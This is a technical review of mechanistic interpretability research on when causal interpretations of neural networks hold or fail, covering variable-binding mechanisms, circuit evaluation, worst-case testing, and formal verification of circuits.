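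SVD keeps the largest components of the sampled activations, so it can drop a feature that is small in the activations but essential on harder inputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar strings in the sample would close some of the gaps, but not those caused by features that the network represents only weakly.

They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for an attention head that seemed to do induction. When they kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, the simplified version agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, or on a test of instructions that used the verb "jump" in new combinations. Earlier work suggests that models which pass this second test represent "jump" much like other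 verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs should work for "jump" too.

### A variable that fails in the middle of a list

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". The usual interpretation was that the model does this with a single variable, position: it identifies that "pie" is in the second clause and then retrieves the name from that clause. The best evidence for this came from prompts with only two or three clauses.

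In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 clauses and designed activation swaps for which rival interpretations predict different answers. Suppose the four clauses of the base prompt pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and its question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the last word of the source prompt into the base prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

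| What the copied activations contribute | Answer to the base prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it the lexical mechanism when a model uses the word in the question, and the reflexive mechanism when it uses the pointer. These models need the pointer because information in them moves only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", nothing about "tea" can move back to "Tim", so a model can't find "Tim" by looking for a name that carries the word "tea". Instead, "tea" carries a pointer to "Tim".

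The swap above can't distinguish a pointer from the finished answer, since both give "pie". The researchers changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the base prompt. The model did not answer "cod" after this swap, but it did when they copied activations at the next layer. The earlier layer must therefore hold something that works only if the base prompt contains a matching word.

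In Gemma 2 2B with 20 clauses, position controlled the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from clauses near the right position, as if the position signal had become imprecise. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when it came first. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

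The problem had not shown up in short lists because each clause in a list of two is either first or last. Position became less reliable in the middle of the list as the researchers lengthened it from 3 clauses to 20. This blurring might help explain why the circuits that Rai and colleagues found transferred better between neighbouring positions.

### Combining three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a causal model that uses all three variables. It gives the candidate answer in clause i a score of

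Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] · 1[i = i_R].

i_P is the clause picked out by position, i_L the clause picked out by the word in the question, and i_R the clause picked out by the pointer. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width, σ, depends on where i_P falls in the list. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the w terms are weights learned from data. In the swap above, "pie" is in the third clause, so it gets the full pointer weight plus a small amount from the bell curve centred on the second clause.

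A list of 20 has 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. The researchers ran 150 swaps for each combination and averaged the probabilities. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

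| Causal model | Average similarity to Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position as a single point instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.50 |
| Position only, as a single point | 0.44 |

Position alone does worse than treating every clause equally because it puts all the probability on one clause, which is often wrong.

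If the network gave two answers a probability of 50% each and the causal model gave one of them 100%, the similarity would still be 0.69, so a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that the causal model predicts 95% of answers. The test combinations also came from the same task and list length. The causal model has separate lexical and reflexive weights for each of the 20 positions, so it would need new weights for a longer list.

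To test longer contexts, the researchers inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between clauses. The balance between the mechanisms barely changed as the prompts grew to ten times their original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and position and near-misses determined slightly more of the answers. At 10,000 tokens, the position signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The three variables still described what the model was doing, but weights fitted to short prompts would probably have been wrong for long ones. The researchers measured only which mechanism determined the answer on these prompts, so there is no long-context figure to compare with the 0.95.

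Two other checks were more reassuring. Choosing at random among 12 phrasings for each clause did not change the pattern. When the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-clause prompt, the results still depended mainly on the number of clauses.

### Can known variables predict a model's mistakes?

Huang, Tao and colleagues provide more favourable evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They wanted to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt was correct, without knowing the correct answer. They took high-level models from earlier research and located their variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by running DAS on ordinary prompts that it answered correctly.

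In their main method, counterfactual simulation, the researchers copy a variable's activations from the new prompt into several ordinary prompts and count how often the output matches the high-level model's prediction. In the simplest case, the predicted output is the language model's own answer to the new prompt. If most outputs match, the researchers predict that this answer is correct, assuming that the language model computed the variable in its usual way.

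The other method, value probing, needs no swaps for the new prompt. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations that represent it, and treats the classifier's confidence as a sign that the model is right. Confidence should be low when the activations fall between those typical of each value.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence in its answer, and with probes trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. The probes read either the last word of the prompt or the activations left over after removing the causal variable. There were five tasks:

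- IOI.
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price falls within a range.
- RAVEL, which asks for a city's country.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP, in which the model must pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

For each task, the researchers made two changes that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, including these six:

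| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Best ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, example cities from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

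On average, it improved on the earlier methods by 13.84%. Value probing was much less reliable, and scored only 0.61 on Chinese names.

An ordinary probe can score well on familiar prompts but much worse on new ones. On PriceTag, the best one scored 0.96 with dollar signs, ahead of counterfactual simulation's 0.91, but only 0.63 with the new sign. Scores can also depend on where the probe is applied. With Chinese names, a probe scored 0.61 at the last word of the prompt and 0.81 at the location of the causal variable. For MMLU and UnlearnHP, the variable is at the last word, and the two probes scored almost the same.

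This is good evidence that an alignment found on ordinary prompts can still locate useful information on altered ones, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is accurate there. Counterfactual simulation relies on the interpretation failing on some altered prompts, and works to the extent that these failures coincide with wrong answers. AUC also measures only how well the success rate of swaps ranks right answers above wrong ones. If 40% of swaps succeeded on every prompt the model got right and 30% on every prompt it got wrong, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though the interpretation failed on most swaps.

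The method could also miss some mistakes. If the model wrongly computes that a price is below the upper limit but represents this result in the usual way, the swaps will succeed and the method will classify the wrong answer as correct. Huang and colleagues found that some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

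### Ranking methods on held-out data

Mueller and colleagues use their benchmark, MIB, to compare methods for finding variables as well as circuits. Entrants submit a location in the network and an invertible map from the activations there to features. They fit the map on training data, tune it on validation data and can try it on a public test set. The organisers then score it on a private test set, using IIA (or, for IOI, the error in the predicted logit difference).

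One variable is the carry in two-digit addition. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's changes it from 1 to 0, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The benchmark excludes prompts that the model gets wrong, so a high score is not evidence of how the model makes mistakes.

The four sets of IOI data share no names, objects, places or sentence templates. This is a valuable safeguard, because testing on new names exposed the false alignment that Sutter and colleagues had trained on a random network. Most of the other tasks hold out examples of the same kind, which tests generalisation to new samples but not to a new distribution.

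These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B, as the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position of the correct option | Continent of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| All activations at one word | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

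DAS generally did best, as expected, since it was the only method tested that used the high-level model to construct its features. The others used that model only to choose among existing features, or not at all. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The low scores for the carry could mean that Llama has no carry variable or that it encodes the carry non-linearly. In Gemma 2 2B, every method performed at chance.

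High scores can also mislead. On the multiple-choice tasks, swapping all the activations at one word in Llama's best layer scored 100% when the variable was the answer itself, but such a swap can simply move a finished answer from one prompt to another.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved on these results, with methods that use non-linear components finding variables substantially better. Some of the gains may come from variables that DAS can't capture, and some only from the flexibility of the alignments.

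*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that MFA, which learns its features without a high-level model, beat DAS on the continent variable. In Llama, it came within two points of DAS on the other variables tested. MFA still used the high-level model to select features, and the scores come from the validation set. The result suggests that DAS won't always lead, but it doesn't show whether the variables would hold for other kinds of prompts.

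### Why did some variables hold and others break?

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Friedman et al. and Gur-Arieh et al. checked whether an explanation still matched the network's behaviour. Huang et al. checked whether a variable was still useful for ranking answers, which is an easier test to pass.

The kind of variable probably also matters. Several of the variables that Huang and colleagues used have only two values, such as whether the right name comes first or second, and changing the currency or the language of the names adds no new values. Bracket depth and list position have many values, and the harder inputs either added new ones, such as a depth of 11, or required the network to distinguish more finely between existing ones, such as the ninth and tenth clauses. The success with "jump" fits this explanation because the word was new in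 those combinations but had a familiar role. The gaps in unfamiliar programming languages fit less well, since those languages may not have introduced new values of any variable.

The way researchers choose variables is another possible cause. SVD keeps directions that are prominent in the activations, while DAS searches for directions that control the output. However, the position variable passed causal tests on short lists before it failed on long ones, because the short lists had too few middle positions to reveal the problem. Even with a list of 20, an average over all positions would have shown only that the variable was unreliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored each position separately, so they could see where it failed.

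## How can the inputs on which an interpretation fails be found?

Researchers can score an interpretation separately for each kind of input, such as each position in a list, only if they know which property to sort the inputs by. If they don't, they can work out the property from which swaps succeed and which fail.

### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Li and colleagues do this in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. Their method works as follows:

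1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the interpretation and not the network.
2. Choose a high-level variable and find an alignment for it, for example with DAS. The method is most useful when the IIA is well above chance but far from perfect.
3. Swap the variable between every pair of inputs in a sample. Link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions.
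4. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have links. Set this group aside and search the remaining inputs for another.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to without running any swaps, and test it on unseen inputs.

Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so the search in step 4 is approximate. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely linked.

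A search like this will find some groups by chance, but only small ones. If 24% of the pairs among 512 inputs were linked at random, the largest fully linked group would have seven or eight members.

Rai and colleagues also group inputs, but they do so by which connections matter on each prompt, so their groups don't depend on whether an interpretation passed a test.

### A missing variable

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a logic task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to read six tokens and give the truth value of

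o5 = (o1 AND o2) OR o3.

Each of o1, o2 and o3 depends on whether two particular tokens match. For example, o3 is true if the second token matches the fourth.

The researchers started with a deliberately incomplete high-level model, whose only variable was o5. DAS found o5 almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, where the network has finished computing its answer. It also found an earlier location with an IIA of about 0.78. When the researchers grouped the inputs by their swaps at this earlier location, o1 AND o2 was always false in the larger group and always true in the other.

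This pattern suggests that the location holds only o3. When o1 AND o2 is false, o5 equals o3, so only swaps between the two groups can distinguish them. Suppose o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false in the base, so the answer is True, while o1 and o3 are false in the source, so the answer is False. The swap would change the base's answer to False if the location held o5, but would leave it True if the location held only o3, which is false in both inputs.

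We can check this explanation against the score. Each of o1, o2 and o3 is true half the time, so o1 AND o2 is true a quarter of the time. If the location holds only o3, a swap fails when o3 is false in the source and o1 AND o2 is true in exactly one of the two inputs. The chance of this is ½ × (2 × ¼ × ¾), or about 0.19, so the expected IIA is about 0.81, close to the 0.78 that DAS found.

The high-level model therefore needs another variable, o4 = o1 AND o2. After adding it, the researchers found o4 almost perfectly at one location and less accurately at an earlier one. They grouped the inputs again using the earlier location, and this time o1 was always false in the largest group. They concluded that the network computes o4 from o1 and o2, which completes the formula (o1 AND o2) OR o3. The formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3) always gives the same answers, but it has no step that computes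 o4.

The evidence from this second round is weaker because if o1 is false throughout a group, o4 is false too, so no swap within the group should change anything. Better evidence comes from a separate search with DAS, which located o1 itself at this place in the network.

### Two tests on language models

In the next experiment, Gemma 2 2B Instruct matched people with objects in a list. Each prompt had ten clauses, such as "John fills a cup with beer". With the position of the clause as the only variable, just 24% of pairs had links. Most prompts in the largest group asked about one of the first three clauses or the last, while most prompts outside it asked about the fourth to the ninth. The method recovered the pattern from the original study without anyone sorting the prompts by position.

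Li and colleagues then tried two ways of choosing the region where the interpretation holds. A rule based only on the clause number gave a region with an IIA of 90%, while a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features from inside the model gave one with 98%. Something other than the clause number therefore seems to affect whether the position variable works.

In the third experiment, the researchers used a version of DAS to look for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that carries the language people speak in a city but not the city's country, continent or other attributes. Swapping such a part from Paris into San Francisco would make the model say that people in San Francisco speak French. The IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had links. The method found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an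 IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA.

The 98% is weak evidence that the swaps work. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would score 100%. Li and colleagues treat this alignment as a failure but conclude that it separates a few major languages. Even that conclusion may be too generous, because swaps that did nothing would produce the same groups. Such swaps could also produce a similar overall score. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking, 20% were Spanish-speaking and each of the others had its own language, swaps that did nothing would succeed on about 13% of pairs.

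The same comparison shows which of the other groups provide real evidence. The last column assumes that the four clause positions are equally common.

| Group of inputs | IIA | IIA if swaps did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Logic task, o1 AND o2 false | At least 98% | 50% |
| Logic task, o1 AND o2 true | High | 100% |
| List task, first three clauses and last | 90% | 25% |
| City task, English-speaking cities | About 98% | 100% |

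### What the groups leave out

The method needs a candidate interpretation to start from. Li and colleagues tested it mostly on interpretations with a single variable, and they expect large, accurate groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

The classifiers were also tested only on new inputs of the same kind. For the list task, the unseen prompts had the same template, number of clauses, and pools of names, containers and drinks. A rule that accepts the first three clauses and the last may put the boundary in the wrong place for a list of 20 clauses.

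Testing a circuit only on prompts that the model answers correctly can also miss failures. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four IOI circuits separately on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and wrong. When they replaced activations outside the circuits with averages, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong, where choosing between the two names at random would have matched 50%. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers have similar scores, which makes their choices harder to reproduce, but the gap remained when the researchers compared errors with correct answers whose scores were equally close.

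An interpretation can therefore do very well on the inputs that remain after step 1 and still explain little about the model's mistakes. This matters because someone using the interpretation on a new input may not know whether the model's answer is correct.

### Looking for the worst cases

Instead of grouping inputs, researchers can rank them by how badly an interpretation does. This is the approach of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, who tested the IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than circuits. For each circuit they took 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. They tried every combination, a million pairs in all, and measured how far the circuit's output was from the full model's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

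D = Σ_v M(v) ln(M(v) / C(v)).

M(v) and C(v) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the word v. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 100%, D is 0.69 when the circuit gives it 50% and 4.6 when the circuit gives it 1%.

Pairing every ordinary prompt with every corrupted one is harsher than the tests that researchers used to find these circuits. In the original IOI test, for example, the two prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the harsher test is fair, because the proposed IOI mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object. They also report results for the original pairing:

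| Circuit | All combinations: average | 99th percentile | Worst | Original pairing: average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The averages depend heavily on the pairing, but the IOI circuit has serious failures with either pairing. In one prompt with the original pairing, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob" by a wide margin.

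The very largest figures should be read with some caution. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs from the harsher test, the circuit and the model have the same top answer, yet the divergence is above 13. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top answer must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. That answer can add no more than 10.8 to the divergence, and the rest would have to come from tokens to which the model gave low probability.

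The Greater-Than circuit does better, and its failures are easier to explain. Its worst cases pair a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, with a corrupted prompt that ends in 01 and allows almost any ending. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

The worst cases can also suggest what a circuit lacks. With the original pairing, seven of the ten worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, although the data contained eight kinds of object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. This can't be the whole explanation, because four of the ten worst cases in the harsher test involved a basketball.

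Some failures may come from the replacement activations instead of the input. Seven of the ten worst Docstring cases used the same piece of code as the corrupted prompt, and each time the circuit wrongly answered "file", a word from that code. This looks like the context distortion that Geng and colleagues described. Researchers could find inputs that are difficult in themselves by averaging each input's divergence over many corrupted prompts before ranking the inputs.

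### How many inputs are enough?

A sample will usually miss the worst input of all, but it can limit how common bad inputs are. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a formula for this. Suppose we want an upper bound on a percentile p of the divergence. We take n independent samples, arrange them from smallest to largest, and use the value in place

k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉,

where ε is a safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. The probability that this value really is an upper bound equals the probability of getting fewer than k successes in n trials, when each trial succeeds with probability p.

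For the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.04, 59 samples are enough for 95% confidence. Here k is 0.99 × 59 = 58.41, which rounds up to 59, so the bound is the largest value in the sample. This bound is too low only if all 59 samples fall below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. After 59 tests, a researcher can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 5% of inputs are worse than the worst one seen. Reducing this to 1% of inputs takes 299 tests. Neither result limits how badly the interpretation could fail on the remaining inputs.

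Each prompt appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so the pairs are not independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 93% confidence in a bound on the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005.

Researchers can also focus later tests on the kinds of intervention that have already failed, but this isn't always faster. Asiaee tested this approach on a simplified image classifier that agreed with the original on only about 55% of swaps. Random sampling took a median of 88 tests to establish that the agreement rate was below 70%, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. Random sampling finds common failures quickly, so a directed search should be more useful when failures are rare.

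### Different causal models for different inputs

Once researchers know that an interpretation fails on some inputs, they can use another one for those inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could locate each number separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. Between these layers, several high-level models were partly accurate, including one that first adds two of the numbers and others that keep one number separate.

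The researchers suggest that the same layer can be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they build a combined model that assigns each input to one of several simpler models. For example, the combined model might add x and y first when x is at most 3, and y and z first when x is between 4 and 6.

To assign the inputs, the researchers choose a minimum IIA and test each simple model on swaps between every pair of inputs. For each model, they build a group, starting with the inputs that have the most successful swaps and adding more as long as the group's IIA stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its model, then repeat the process on the remaining inputs. Any leftover inputs go to a trivial model whose only variable is the answer.

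Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report coverage (which they call strength), the share of inputs assigned to the other models. Raising the minimum IIA lowers coverage. Combined models covered more inputs than single models when the minimum was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%.

In a second task from the paper, the model evaluates logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y), with 64 possible inputs. With a minimum IIA of 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs. Some combined models covered 75%, and one covered 88%.

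Swaps that did nothing would account for much of this coverage. Suppose a variable is true for 32 of the 64 inputs. Swapping its value between any two of those 32 should change nothing, so an alignment whose swaps have no effect would cover half the inputs without a failure. A second variable could cover half of the remainder in the same way, for a total of 75%. Only the 88% figure above exceeds this baseline. The addition task is a better test because x has ten possible values, so a group of inputs that share one value covers only a tenth of the total.

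The researchers also built and scored each group on the same inputs, and a group's IIA counts only swaps within that group. If two models each cover 40% of the inputs, only 32% of all pairs fall within one of the two groups, and the score doesn't measure what happens on the other pairs.

### Refinement or rescue?

Any interpretation can reach a high score if researchers discard enough inputs, so a narrower claim needs its own justification. In the earlier adding network, L3 holds x + y up to 9 and L2 holds any excess. After seeing failures, someone who claimed that L3 always carries x + y might limit the claim to inputs where x + y is at most 9. This refinement is honest because anyone can check the condition by adding two numbers, it covers 55% of the inputs, and a single failure within that region would refute the claim. If they instead claimed that L3 carries x + y on whichever inputs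 the swaps succeed, no result could refute the claim.

Real cases are often less clear. In the list task, the rule based on clause numbers is easy to state, while the classifier based on internal features is more accurate but doesn't give us a condition we can put into words. The classifier can still support a legitimate refinement, because it selects prompts before anyone runs a swap on them, so its selections can turn out to be wrong.

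To distinguish refinement from rescue, researchers can fix the high-level model, the alignment and the rule for choosing inputs, then test all three on new inputs from a source named in advance. They should report what share of the new inputs the rule accepts. Among the accepted inputs, they should count only swaps for which the high-level model predicts a changed answer. This excludes swaps between English-speaking cities, which succeed trivially because the predicted answer stays the same.

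Researchers should then repeat the whole procedure on an interpretation they know to be false, with the same freedom to search for a rule. If the false interpretation reaches similar coverage and accuracy, the narrowing could have made almost any interpretation look successful. If it does much worse, the original interpretation has probably captured something real about the network in that region.

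A good refinement should also explain why the boundary is where it is. Researchers can test an explanation by intervening, whereas an arbitrary boundary suggests no intervention to try. In the adding network, the explanation is that L2 is zero whenever x + y is at most 9. The base [8, 7, 2] lies outside this region. When we swap in S1 from the source [1, 3, 5], the high-level model predicts 4 + 2 = 6, but the network outputs 12 because L2 still holds 6. If we also set L2 to zero, the network outputs 6, as predicted.

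Researchers can also extend an interpretation to cover its failures instead of excluding them. Zhang and colleagues extended the original IOI circuit to cover errors it had missed. They searched for omitted attention heads at particular word positions, then fixed their selection before testing it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended one 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The extended circuit also beat random extensions of a similar size and a simple adjustment that favoured the repeated name. However, it is considerably more complicated than the original, with 63 added combinations of head and position.

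## Can an interpretation be proved to hold on every input in a set?

A statistical bound still allows for failures on some untested inputs, however many inputs researchers test, so ruling those failures out takes a proof. This is easy for the adding network, because a computer can run all million swaps. It is harder for images, because pixel values are close to continuous and even a single picture has far more slight variations than anyone could run.

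Programs called neural network verifiers can check whether a condition holds on every input in a set. A researcher supplies a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier calculates the range of values each neuron can take within the region, and splits the region into smaller pieces wherever the ranges are too wide to determine whether the condition holds. It returns a proof that the condition always holds, a counterexample, or no answer within the time limit.

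### Proving that a circuit agrees with its network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, build a verifier into the search for circuits. They define two kinds of agreement. A circuit C in a network G is input-robust if

‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the network, C̄ is everything outside the circuit, α is the fixed set of values that replaces it, and δ is the largest difference we will tolerate between the two outputs. Z is the region of all images in which every pixel is within ε of the corresponding pixel in one of a few chosen images.

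A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen image x,

‖f_C(x | C̄ = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H_C̄(Z).

This time the image stays fixed and the ablation values vary. H_C̄(Z) contains every combination of activations that the components outside the circuit produce on some image in Z.

Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single model. To check input robustness, they feed both halves the same input and have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs. To check patching robustness, they run the full network on any z in the region and pass its activations from outside the circuit to the copy, which runs on x. The verifier then compares the copy's output with the network's known output on x.

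In the faulty adding network, for example, L2 holds any excess of x + y over 9. A circuit made of L1 and L3, with L2 set to zero, gives the same output as the network on [4, 5, 6], which is 15. But if inputs can be fractions and each number can move by up to δ = 0.5, x + y can reach 10, where the outputs differ by 1. The verifier would then return a counterexample such as [4.5, 5.5, 6]. With the same δ, the circuit passes around [1, 3, 5], because x + y never exceeds 5.

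Hadad and colleagues tried this on four small vision networks. The networks recognise objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and predict a control value for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to cover only three images and the regions around them. The search started from the whole network and removed one component at a time. The ordinary version of the search accepted a removal if the circuit stayed within δ on the three images themselves, while the certified version accepted it only if the verifier proved this for the whole of the surrounding regions.

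| Network | Components | ε | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 13 + 11 + 10 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

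All the certified circuits pass by construction. The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average and found slightly smaller circuits, but most of those circuits failed somewhere in the region. The difference in pass rates would probably be smaller if the ordinary search had also tried a few altered images. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

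For the three classifiers, the condition covers only the score for the correct class, and the tolerance is 2 for objects and digits and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit can therefore pass even if it gives a different answer from the network. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary MNIST circuits passed.

Larger regions quickly make the certified circuits less useful. With ε = 0.05 on MNIST, no ordinary circuit passed, and the certified ones contained 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average. With ε = 0.01 on TaxiNet, they contained 7.9 of the 8 filters. We learn little from certifying circuits this large, because the whole network always matches its own output.

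Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed the test for patching robustness, depending on the network. Passing is only weak evidence of sufficiency, because the replacement activations come from images almost identical to x and so keep nearly all the information that ablation is supposed to remove. If ε were zero, even an empty circuit would pass. In a related experiment that combined both kinds of robustness, the search returned one empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. A proof that a circuit determines the output whatever the rest of the network contributes would have to cover a region containing very different images, and verification was already difficult on small regions. On CIFAR-10, certifying patching robustness took 90 minutes per circuit and left an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters in place.

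### How small are the certified regions?

At the value of ε used for CIFAR-10, people can barely tell the altered images from the originals. The region around a photograph of a bird contains an enormous number of images, but it doesn't include another photograph of the same bird.

The gap is easier to measure in language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about single attention heads, such as which word a head attends to most. Each proof covers every input that can be made by changing each number in a sentence's word vectors by at most ε. They examined two heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had both classified as detectors of repeated names in the IOI circuit. On 60 unaltered sentences, the first head showed the expected attention pattern every time and the second 36 times. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues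 could prove that the word the first head attended to most stayed the same for all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the second head on only one.

This difference between the heads is real, and looking at their attention on single sentences would understate it. But by Zhang and colleagues' calibration, even a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so each region contains no sentence other than the original. At 0.002, the guarantee failed for both heads. These results concern the first layer, where the calculation is rigorous. For deeper layers, the researchers estimate part of the error from samples and add a safety margin, which is not a proof.

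### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. It combines six components by XOR, so the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The two copies of x₁ cancel, and v₄ and v₅ cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

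| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one component or group breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Removing one component at a time can get stuck long before the smallest circuit. Starting from all six, a search can discard v₆. After that, every single removal breaks the circuit, because it leaves one member of a cancelling pair without its partner or takes away v₁. The search stops at five components when one would do. (Hadad and colleagues give these five as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but they are locally minimal too.)

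Two circuits can also give incompatible explanations of the same network even when both can be proved faithful and subset-minimal. The circuit with v₂ and v₄ produces x₂ by combining x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂, whereas v₁ copies x₂ directly.

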